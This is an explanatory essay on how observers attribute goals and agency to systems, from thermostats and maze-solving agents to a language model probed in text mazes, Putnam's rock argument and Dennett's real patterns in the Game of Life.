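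How well a description predicts also depends on the question. A repairer who wants to know why a thermostat's contact keeps sticking needs a description that includes the metal and the dirt on it, while a gas company forecasting demand may do best by treating ten thousand houses as one system. Either could find out that a different description would have worked better. The best description is therefore relative to what the observer wants to know, but for a given question it depends on predictive success rather than the observer's taste.

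Testing predictions can correct the purpose people ascribe to a device. A thermostat holds the temperature at its sensor at 20 degrees, though most of us would say it holds the room at 20, which is the householder's purpose. William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, argued in *Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978) that engineers tend to name what a device controls after the user's purposes, whereas a living control system can be organised only around effects on its own inputs. The temperature at the thermostat's sensor is usually close to that of the room, so both descriptions predict the same switching. But if someone puts a warm lamp under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets colder, as only the description based on the sensor predicts.

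## A dot crossing a maze: testing for goals by comparison and intervention

Putting a lamp under the thermostat's sensor distinguishes between two purposes that someone had already thought of, but most behaviour is consistent with many more. Suppose a dot on a screen moves through a maze and stops at a piece of cheese. Its goal may be the cheese or the corner where the cheese lies, or it may only be following a wall. A researcher can compare how well these explanations predict the dot's path, or change the maze and watch what the dot does.

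### Why behaviour fits too many goals

In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A program then learns a rule for choosing actions, called a policy, that earns as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the researcher starts with the policy and looks for the reward function.

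Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The function that gives zero reward for everything is always one of them, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. If every path gives the dot zero reward, no path is better than any other, so whatever the dot does is optimal. This function is easy to dismiss because it fits every path equally well and so can't predict which one the dot will take.

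The problem gets worse once we stop assuming that the dot plans well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy *π*:

p(R) = π.

An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to split it into a planner and a reward, and for any reward at all there is some planner that gives the observed policy. If the dot heads for the cheese from every square, all of these explanations fit:

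- The dot wants the cheese and plans well.
- The dot wants to avoid the cheese and plans as badly as possible, always taking the worst step.
- The dot wants nothing, and its planner produces these steps whatever the reward is.
- The dot looks only one step ahead, and its reward is for taking exactly the steps that it takes.

Watching the dot for longer cannot show whether it wants the cheese or wants to avoid it, since both explanations predict the same steps everywhere. But if somebody improved the dot's planning, a dot that wanted the cheese would still go for it, while one that wanted to avoid it would move away. This ambiguity matters to anyone building a machine to help people get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on an earlier theorem, conclude that whatever such a machine does, some reward function that fits all its observations would make its loss at least half the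 largest possible.

Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The last two explanations do very well by this measure because they add almost nothing to the policy itself. The explanation that the dot hates cheese and plans badly needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

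The proof requires a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as changing a sign are short. In a contrived language, any explanation can be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would accept for a human being is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify all our biases. That argument is weaker for the dot, because "It wants the cheese and plans well" is also short and may be as simple as the empty explanations.

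People nevertheless attribute goals to one another all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how well they plan, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. Anyone who tests a machine for goals has to make such assumptions too.

### Comparing agents with devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) ask whether assuming a goal helps to predict the path. They compare two groups of hypotheses, which formalize Dennett's intentional and physical stances. An agent hypothesis is that the system has a particular goal and takes good steps towards it, while a device hypothesis is that the system follows a particular rule that maps inputs directly to outputs.

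Each group gives the observed path a probability, averaged over the hypotheses in the group. If these probabilities are *A* for agents and *D* for devices, and the two groups start at even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = A / (A + D).

Suppose the dot takes six steps straight to the right. A tester lists 16 possible goals and assumes that an agent takes the best step with probability 0.9. Only one goal makes all six steps the best ones, and the other 15 add little, so

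A ≈ 0.9⁶ / 16 ≈ 0.033.

A dot that picked one of four directions at random would take this path with probability (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024. The agent wins by about 136 to 1. But a random mover is a weak rival. Suppose the tester's devices each keep to one of the four directions with probability 0.9. Then

D ≈ 0.9⁶ / 4 ≈ 0.133,

and the device beats the agent by 4 to 1. Both predict each step equally well. The device wins only because the tester listed four directions and 16 goals, and with two goals on the list the agent would have won by 2 to 1.

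Suppose a wall now blocks the dot's path, with one narrow way round it. The dot goes two squares right, one up, two right, one down and two right, and arrives at the same place. All eight steps are the best ones for an agent with that goal, which gives 0.9⁸/16, or about 0.027. The device that keeps right predicts six of the steps, but the steps up and down each have a probability of only 1/30, because the remaining 0.1 has to cover three directions. This gives 0.9⁶ × (1/30)² / 4, or about 0.00015. These figures favour the agent by about 182 to 1. A detour that ends in the same place is harder to explain without a goal than a straight path is.

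Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypotheses covered four possible goals, one for each balloon. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's moves could depend only on what was in front of it and on its last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. Each score in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability, so lower is better. A difference of 2.3 means a factor of ten in probability, and the odds are calculated from the difference between the two scores.

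| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, about 290 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, about 110 billion to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, about 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
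| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, about 12 to 1 |

The method still classifies the clumsy route to the blue balloon as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction leads there. It gives the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device's. Neither group predicts that path well, but the method has no option for "neither".

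For the path with a change of direction, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can occasionally switch goals. Agents that keep one goal throughout score 92.14 on the same path, which puts the odds at about a trillion to one in favor of the devices. The triangle made the same moves in both cases, so the verdict depended on whether the testers thought an agent might switch goals.

The experimenter also chose the triangle's moves. If they served a goal, it was the experimenter's, as with the cardboard triangles in Heider and Simmel's film. The method can show that something is steering towards a balloon, but not whether the triangle is doing the steering.

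A system can count as an agent here even if it only reacts. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of its behavior.

The moves come from the system, but the tester supplies the goals, the devices and their starting weights, and these can affect the result. Suppose the tester adds a fifth device to the detour test, one that follows the wall on its right. It would take the same eight steps around the obstacle, so D rises to about 0.9⁸/5, or 0.086, and the device wins again, by about 3 to 1. A tester could even allow every rule that a computer can follow. One of those rules would work out the best route to the goal, so the agents could then win only by a limited margin. Orseau and colleagues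 suggest giving less weight to rules that take a long time to compute.

Moving the goal would distinguish the wall-follower from the agent. If the cheese is moved to a side passage on the left, the agent should turn into it and the wall-follower should walk past.

### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, as if somebody had chosen it for that purpose, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

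Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the other way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing directly affects another:

choice → position → cheese eaten.

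The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right and 0.30 if it goes left.

They then add a second layer to the graph. Each of the three items gets a mechanism, which determines how that item depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the one for the position is how slippery the ice is, and the one for the cheese is where it usually lies. A researcher changes one mechanism at a time and looks for a change in the decision rule:

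- She moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left. Going right now succeeds only 30% of the time, and the mouse should switch to going left.
- She makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips three times out of four. It should now choose left in order to slide right.
- She hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then ignores changes in the ice, it cared about its position only for the sake of the cheese.
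- She puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. If it now ignores where the cheese is, its earlier responses depended on what its choice would bring about. A mouse that still turned towards the cheese would be reacting to it by reflex.

The procedure uses these results to label the choice as a decision and the cheese as what the decision is for. Nobody has to specify beforehand which item is the agent's choice or what the agent wants. The mouse must be able to learn of each change, for example over many trials, because otherwise the change would not test whether it adapts.

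A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It can compensate for an open window, but not for a change in what its own switching does. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy does not change.

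Counting the creation process as part of the system shows where a device's apparent purpose came from, but the result then depends heavily on where we draw the system's boundary. A plumber who cuts a stone to block a pipe would have cut a bigger one for a wider pipe, so the plumber and the stone together are an agent, but we learn nothing from this about the stone itself. A language model is an intermediate case. Its weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay fixed when people use it, but it may well adapt if the prompt explains that "left" now moves it right. It could then pass the test even if we don't count its training process.

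Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change, which real mice do not. A mouse that wanted the cheese but never worked out how the ice affected its movement would look less like an agent than it is. Another assumption is that no two agents share a goal. When a human and a robot work towards the same thing, the procedure counts them as one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake.

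Kenton and colleagues also admit that the labels depend on which variables the researcher puts in the graph. If she leaves out the cheese, she will conclude from the procedure that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. Her choice of variables can also change the number of agents. Some learning programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed graph of such a program shows two agents with different aims, and a coarser graph shows one. Kenton and colleagues write that a choice of variables is in a sense a frame, which anticipates Abel and colleagues' argument about causal variables.

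The tester therefore chooses the variables, the changes and how the system learns of them, but whether its policy changes depends on the system. This test gives stronger evidence than a path alone. The tester cannot make the wall-follower turn off towards the cheese by adding devices to her list.

### Testing how a system processes information

Kagan and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a list of goals. The tester feeds a system a varying signal and compares its output with the input to determine whether it belongs to their Class III, whose members change their own rule for processing input.

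Kagan and colleagues tried this on three simulated devices: a thermostatic switch, a memristor (an electrical component whose resistance depends on past voltage or current), and a memristor with a slow mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity and baseline to its recent activity. When they plotted output against input, the switch gave two fixed responses. The ordinary memristor repeatedly traced the same loop, which is a sign of memory, while the adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted.

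They also raised the signal's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second and measured how strongly each device responded over windows of about four seconds. The switch responded with constant strength, and the ordinary memristor settled to a constant strength. The adaptive memristor became more sensitive as the frequency rose, and the delay between its input and output grew slowly. The switch had no delay, and the ordinary memristor had a constant one.

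The simulated thermostat represents real thermostats poorly because a clock turns it on and off regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat switches in response to the temperature. The simulation therefore doesn't show that ordinary thermostats belong in the lowest class.

There is a more general difficulty with the line between Class II and Class III. Kagan and colleagues write the simplest Class III system as

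Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ),

where *T* is the rule for processing input, *R* is the system's output, and *G* determines how the rule changes. But *G* itself never changes. If a tester counts *T* as part of the system's memory, the whole system follows a fixed rule and drops to Class II. The drift in the adaptive memristor's output is real either way, but the tester decides whether to call it a change of memory or a change of rule.

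The same choice would arise with a language model, which Kagan and colleagues did not test. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the text so far affects how the model treats the next sentence. A tester will put the model in Class II if they regard that text as stored memory, and in Class III if they regard it as changing the rule.

### A language model in the maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model in the position of the dot. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a maze written as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Because the model could see the whole maze, the researchers could calculate the best moves exactly.

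The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in 7-by-7 mazes and 78.7% of the time in 15-by-15 mazes. It made no mistakes in mazes without inner walls, and 66.6% of its moves were optimal in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was evidently responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

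Failure is harder to interpret, because a system may have a goal and be bad at finding the way to it. Arghal and colleagues cite a measure by Everitt and colleagues that takes a model's abilities into account, and report that it gives different results from performance alone. They also tested the model in mazes with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it.

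In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal in 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. A tester who considered only the goal in the prompt would count the trips to the key as errors, but some of them would count as successes if the tester listed the key as a goal.

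The prompt set the goal in all these mazes, so the results don't show how a model would choose a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose which goals to pursue. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models kept to a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved much alike.

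Arghal and colleagues also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity what was in each square of the maze. The probe was about 75% accurate on activity from before the model reasoned about its move, and 60% accurate on activity from afterwards. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions, but it recovered the walls poorly. They trained another probe to read the model's coming moves. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, where chance is 25%.

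The decoded map can be used to tell a lack of ability from a lack of a goal. If the model goes left because it has the goal in the wrong place, the move is wrong in the real maze but still aimed at the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. Some of these would match by chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. The real maze generally accounted for the model's moves better than a decoded map with one position each for the model and the goal. The decoded maps did better when Arghal and colleagues allowed several candidate positions for each. They see this as a sign that the model is uncertain where things are, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

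Decoding a map from the model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. The researchers chose what the probe should look for, and a probe can find information that has no effect on the next move. Testing whether the model uses the map requires changing the map inside the model and checking whether the moves change too. Arghal and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by copying in activity from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. Doing this in one layer of the network, at the points where they had decoded the map, had no effect. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model processes the maze or just before it outputs its move. Replacing all the activity where the model processes the maze is almost the same as showing it a different maze, so the experiment leaves open whether the decoded map guides the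 moves.

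## The wall and the glider: when a description is more than the describer's choice

Arghal and colleagues chose how their probe would translate a language model's activity into a map. If researchers can make such a translation as complicated as they like, they might always be able to find a map. Philosophers had earlier raised a similar worry about computers. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor. He thought that some pattern in the movements of the wall's vast number of molecules has the same structure as the program's steps, so the wall is running the program under a description that picks out this pattern. He added that a big enough wall would be running any program, including whatever programs run in the brain.

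### A rock that runs every program

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar claim in more detail in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he held that every ordinary object runs every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a table that fixes which state follows which. One of the simplest alternates between two states, A and B.

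Take a rock and divide four minutes of its history into four stages. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Call its states in the four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. Now let A stand for "r1 or r3" and B for "r2 or r4":

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 |
| Machine | A | B | A | B |

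The rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so in this sense it has run the machine. For a machine that goes A, B, C and then stays in C, we would only need to group the states differently, so that C stands for "r3 or r4". The method works for any table and any length of time, because the rock is in a new state at every step.

Suppose somebody calls a robot autonomous because it runs a program that compares its situation with a goal and chooses the step that brings it closer. If Putnam is right, a rock runs the same program under some grouping of its states. Either rocks are autonomous too, or running that program has nothing to do with autonomy. Rohde and Stewart's fortified ascription would also be undermined, because no test could refute a hypothesis about the mechanism if that hypothesis were true of everything.

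The argument threatens only those ascriptions that rest on a system's abstract organisation, such as its program. Whether a boy is steering the vacuum cleaner by phone doesn't depend on how anyone groups the machine's states, and whether a cell produces its own membrane is a question of chemistry.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that a machine's table covers more than one run. It specifies what would follow each state however the system got into it, including states that never came up. Putnam has matched only a trace, the list of states from a single run. If a cloud had passed over the rock in the second minute, r1 might have led to a state in neither group. And if the table also has C leading to D and D leading back to C, nothing about the rock's four minutes determines what it would have done in C.

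However, Chalmers found that an object can meet this condition, in a weak form, very cheaply. It needs a clock, which is a part that ticks through 1, 2, 3 and so on whatever happens around it, and a dial, which is a part that stays at whatever setting somebody gives it. Marks scratched on a rock would do for a dial. We can then group the combined states like this:

| | Odd ticks | Even ticks |
|---|---|---|
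| Dial at 1 | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D |

With the dial at 1, the object reliably alternates between A and B. If someone had set the dial to 2, the object would have alternated between C and D. Although the object is only a clock with a dial, every entry in the machine's table now holds for it, including the entries that this run didn't use.

Chalmers concludes that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind, because each starting state leads to a single sequence that nothing can alter. A videotape of someone's life might go through the same sequence of states as the person, but it would play on unchanged if you shouted at it. He therefore adds inputs, so that the next state depends on both the current state and what the machine receives. A plain clock can't meet this requirement, because it ticks the same way whatever happens around it.

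Even this is not enough, because an object can keep a record of every input it receives. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, and we can again group those states however we like. Chalmers imagines a device that outputs zero for any number it is given, and another that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add a dial and a record of past inputs to the first device, it counts as carrying out the second device's whole calculation.

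His remedy is to require that a state have parts. In what he calls a combinatorial-state automaton, each part of the abstract state must correspond to a separate region of the object, and the regions must affect one another as the table requires, for every combination of their states. A thermostat, for example, has a setting, a temperature reading and a switch. If the setting is 20 and the reading is 18, the heater should be on. If we turn the setting down to 15 without changing the reading, the heater should go off. To show that a wall contains such a thermostat, we would have to find a region for each part and get the switch's region to respond when we altered the setting's. A program like WordStar has far more parts, and a wall has almost no chance of satisfying all the connections between them.

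One kind of false case remains. If every part of an object stored the whole previous state of every other part, we could still choose a grouping that works. But with three parts, such an object would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers is satisfied that no realistic object could do this, though he thinks a better definition would exclude it in principle. He suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition but leaves the details open. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

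### What is left for the observer

Searle had expected this reply. He concedes that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations among a program's states, would probably rule out the claim that a wall runs WordStar. His deeper objection is that nothing in physics makes a voltage a 0 or a 1. Somebody has to interpret it that way, so on his view computation always depends on an observer.

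Chalmers grants that an observer can choose among descriptions, because most objects run more than one automaton. But once she has chosen one, whether the object runs it is an objective question. Computation is therefore relative to a chosen description, as speed is relative to a frame of reference, but it doesn't depend on people's acceptance, as money does. Even if everyone believed that the wall was running WordStar, changing one region of it would still not change the others as the program requires.

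Searle may be right that a state is a symbol only if someone reads it as one. This matters less than it seems for most questions about autonomy, because a thermostat's setting can control the heater without being a symbol. Searle groups thermostats with carburettors as things that people define by their physical effects, and he notes that nobody claims a carburettor can be made from just any material.

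The freedom to choose an automaton can still affect the answer. In a 2012 paper in *Minds and Machines*, Shagrir argues that Chalmers's conditions, and others like them, allow a single object to run several complex automata at once. If running the right automaton is enough for a mind, such an object might have several minds. Chalmers accepts this, and suggests ascribing mental properties to an object together with an automaton. Autonomy would need the same treatment. If a computer runs one program that waits for approval before each step and another that doesn't, we have to specify which program we mean before asking whether the computer works autonomously.

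Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, challenges Chalmers with a different argument. He gives up Putnam's full claim and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system goes through the trace of an automaton running its program. If a person's experience depends only on what actually happens in him, a trace may be all that matters. Chalmers mentions a similar worry from Tim Maudlin, who doubted that cutting an idle connection in the brain could change what anyone experiences. This problem is serious for theories of consciousness but less so for autonomy, which depends more on how a system would respond to changes. On a mild day, a working thermostat and one whose signal has stuck at "off" may leave identical records. People call only the first one working because it would turn on the heat in the cold.

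### The same problem in neural networks

Asking what a system would have done does not by itself limit how complicated the translation can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows why this matters for causal abstraction, a method researchers now use to test whether a neural network carries out a given algorithm. They translate the network's activity into the algorithm's variables, change one variable inside the network, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The method therefore covers what the network would do in other states.

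With no limit on the translation, however, any algorithm fits any network perfectly under mild conditions. In experiments on two tasks, algorithms fit even untrained networks with random weights almost perfectly. The translations also worked on data that the researchers had not used to find them, so a check on fresh data would not have exposed the problem. A sufficiently flexible translation can evidently perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

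The paper recommends linear translations, a simple kind, where there is reason to expect the network to store the relevant information linearly. Otherwise researchers have to weigh how well a translation fits against how complicated it is. That requires some way of measuring a description's complexity, which is easier in a simulated world where everything is visible.

### The Game of Life

The British mathematician John Conway invented the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, introduced it to a wide audience. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead. Time advances in steps called generations. At each step, every cell follows the same rule, which depends on how many of its eight neighbours are live:

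- If exactly three neighbours are live, the cell is live in the next generation.
- If exactly two are live, it stays as it is.
- With any other number, it is dead in the next generation.

Nobody plays the game in the usual sense, because the starting pattern determines everything that follows. One live cell on its own, or a pair, vanishes at once. A square of four never changes, and a row of three flips between horizontal and vertical. According to LifeWiki's *Glider*, Richard K. Guy discovered the glider in 1969. It has five live cells and goes through four shapes, after which the original shape reappears one cell further along a diagonal. In this diagram, # marks a live cell and the numbers are generations:

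```
0         1         2         3         4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

People who watch the Game of Life see a glider crawl across the grid and can predict where it will be, even though no cell moves and the rule does not mention gliders. In *The "Life" cellular automaton* (1975), McCarthy proposed the game as a simplified model of the whole world, and Dennett later used it to ask when a pattern is really there.

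### A description that saves something

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts with pictures of 900 dots, in which a program has printed black bars and then scattered random errors. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If there are few errors, a message like "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is shorter. As the errors increase, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than sending every dot. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing them item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

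The saving for a glider is easy to calculate. Suppose one crosses an otherwise empty grid of 100 by 100 cells for 40 generations. There are 10,000 cells, so it takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, to specify one of them. Listing the five live cells in every generation takes

5 × 40 × 13.3 ≈ 2,700 bits.

We can instead describe it as a glider. Its starting position takes 14 whole bits. Its direction takes 2, because there are four diagonal directions, and its phase takes another 2, because there are four shapes. The total is 18 bits.

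We also have to state what a glider is and how it moves, which takes a fixed number of bits however long the glider travels. If that took 500 bits, the glider description would be shorter than the list from the eighth generation on, because the list grows by about 66 bits per generation.

Another short description lists the five live cells in the first generation, which takes about 66 bits, and adds the rule of the game. This determines everything that follows without mentioning gliders. But to find the live cells after 40 generations, we would have to apply the rule 40 times. With the glider, we only have to move the original shape ten cells along its diagonal. The glider description's main advantage over this rival is that it makes prediction easier, which Dennett cares about as much as the length of the description.

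The saving can be enormous. In principle, a computer built from gliders and other patterns in the game could play chess against itself. Using figures from the science writer William Poundstone, Dennett puts its size at about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres wide if each cell were a millimetre across. Someone who knew how to read the pattern could predict the next chess move by working out which move was best, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray debris might break the machine. But the pattern she relies on is real by Dennett's standard, even though the game contains only cells that switch on and off.

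His standard also excludes the rock. Putnam's grouping needs a new entry for each new state, so it grows as fast as the list it was supposed to shorten. It also doesn't help with prediction, because the only way to decide whether r5 belongs to A or B is to look up what the machine should do next. Dennett rejects a similar trick with the dot pictures. "F" seems like a very short description of a picture, but a system that names every possible picture of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long.

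### Two observers and the same data

Two people can find different patterns in the same data and both do well. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown, who has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, makes fewer errors but has to work harder.

Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and each wins a coin for a correct guess and loses one for a mistake. If Jones can make 1,000 bets in an hour and Brown only 100, Jones gains 500 coins and Brown 90. Jones could not make this profit if the pattern behind the bets were an illusion, even if Brown calls it a mere appearance.

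The two patterns here are compatible, because Brown's only adds detail to Jones's. Dennett thinks interpreters can also disagree more deeply. Brown and Jones might attribute different beliefs and wishes to a woman named Ella and make different predictions about her, even on a matter of life and death. Each is sometimes wrong and attributes the errors to noise. If both succeed equally often in the long run, and their errors show no pattern that either could use to improve, Dennett holds that no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believes.

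This gives the observer a real but limited choice, because neither Jones nor Brown can make a useless pattern useful by preferring it. Dennett compares interpreting people with astrology, whose followers also see a rich system of patterns in events. He remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to other people. He also accepts that an interpretation can be plainly wrong, for instance when someone can save it only by inventing ever stranger beliefs for Ella.

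### Too permissive or not realist enough

One complaint about Dennett's standard is that it counts too many patterns as real. Describing the glider's grid cell by cell for 40 generations takes 400,000 bits, but listing the live cells takes only 2,700 because nearly every cell is dead. By that standard, "this grid is nearly empty" describes a real pattern too. McAllister raised a related difficulty for the philosophers James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that the world contains relatively few phenomena. Data show many patterns, and a saving in bits does not tell us which of them are evidence of a phenomenon.

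Dennett partly answers this in a footnote about causes. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its typeface. Anyone who finds a pattern that predicts the effects of such changes has found a causal power. This is a stricter test than compression. Knowing about gliders helps to predict when a glider will hit an obstacle that someone places in its path, but knowing that the grid is nearly empty helps very little. However, Dennett does not make this test part of his definition.

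Critics on the opposite side object that a pattern which saves work for an observer is not real enough. As Dennett describes him, the philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if there are matching structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. Dennett replies that many small processes can produce an orderly result without a perfect copy of that order anywhere inside. He shows this with a second set of pictures, in which dots fall loosely around certain positions and a simple procedure then sharpens the edges. The pictures look much like the printed bars, although no part of the process specified clean bars. Dennett leaves it to others to decide whether his own view is a kind of realism, saying that the view is clearer than the label.

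Millhouse (2021) finds this unsatisfactory because it leaves unclear how far Dennett is committed to realism. He proposes to measure how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program should be able to carry out the interpretation. This fits both main cases, since a short program can find a glider among the cells, but a program that read WordStar from the movements of molecules would probably have to contain most of WordStar's steps. Research on neural networks also has to consider how complex the translation is. The measure still requires someone to choose a programming language and decide how short is short enough.

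Even a pattern that passes all these tests may matter only to observers. The Didabots' heaps are easy to describe and predict, but the robots do nothing to maintain them. To find out which differences matter to the system itself, an observer has to look at how the system responds to them.

### Which surroundings matter to a glider

Randall Beer, who studies artificial life, carried out such an investigation on the glider. In *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004), he examined it in Maturana and Varela's terms. Its cells keep switching on and off, and each configuration produces the next in a cycle that keeps the glider going. He then set out to learn everything that can happen to a glider in a single generation, and published the results in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014).

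Beer first had to decide where a glider ends. He included the five live cells and the 17 dead cells that touch them, since the live cells can go through their cycle only if those neighbours are dead. A ring of 24 other cells surrounds these 22. Each can be live or dead, so a glider can have 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, immediate surroundings. As it moves, the glider alternates between two basic shapes, which Beer calls the wedge and the rocket. He tried every possible surrounding on each shape.

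In 16,683,428 of these surroundings, the glider falls apart whichever shape it has. The remaining 93,788 leave at least one of the shapes intact as a glider, and they fall into six classes according to what happens:

| Shape | Number of surroundings | What happens to the glider |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 8,320 | It carries on as it would in an empty grid |
| Wedge | 21,112 | It keeps its direction but skips a stage of its cycle |
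| Wedge | 8,192 | It turns back |
| Wedge | 34,816 | It turns back, in the mirror image of the shape above |
| Rocket | 15,456 | It carries on as it would in an empty grid |
| Rocket | 7,040 | It turns through a right angle |

The numbers add up to slightly more than 93,788 because 1,148 surroundings let either shape carry on undisturbed.

Beer also showed how the classes follow from the rule of the game. For example, in one of the cases where a wedge turns back, a dead cell has to stay dead for a new glider shape to form. It has three live neighbours inside the glider and one neighbour outside it. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, which would spoil the shape, so the outside neighbour must also be live. Similar reasoning about the other cells gives the whole class.

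Beer calls these six classes the glider's *Umwelt*, borrowing Uexküll's term. They don't match any categories an onlooker would think of. Fans of the game call one stationary pattern an eater, because it can destroy a glider in four generations and then repair itself. They see a predator and its prey, but the table has no class for predators. The glider can only change into another of its own states or cease to exist.

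Two gliders in an otherwise empty grid can't change each other's course without destroying at least one of them. A glider changes course only when there are live cells in at least two separate places around it, and a single other glider never supplies them. If both survive an encounter, each continues as if the other had not been there. An observer might still think they had met and let each other pass.

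### How far outside knowledge goes

Beer worked out from outside exactly which surroundings have the same effect on the glider and which have different effects. He did not have to rely on an onlooker's concepts, as the woman on the shore does in the submarine parable. Anyone who starts with his definition of a glider and applies the rule correctly will also get 93,788. By contrast, we could group the states of Putnam's rock in any way we liked, and no result could count against our grouping.

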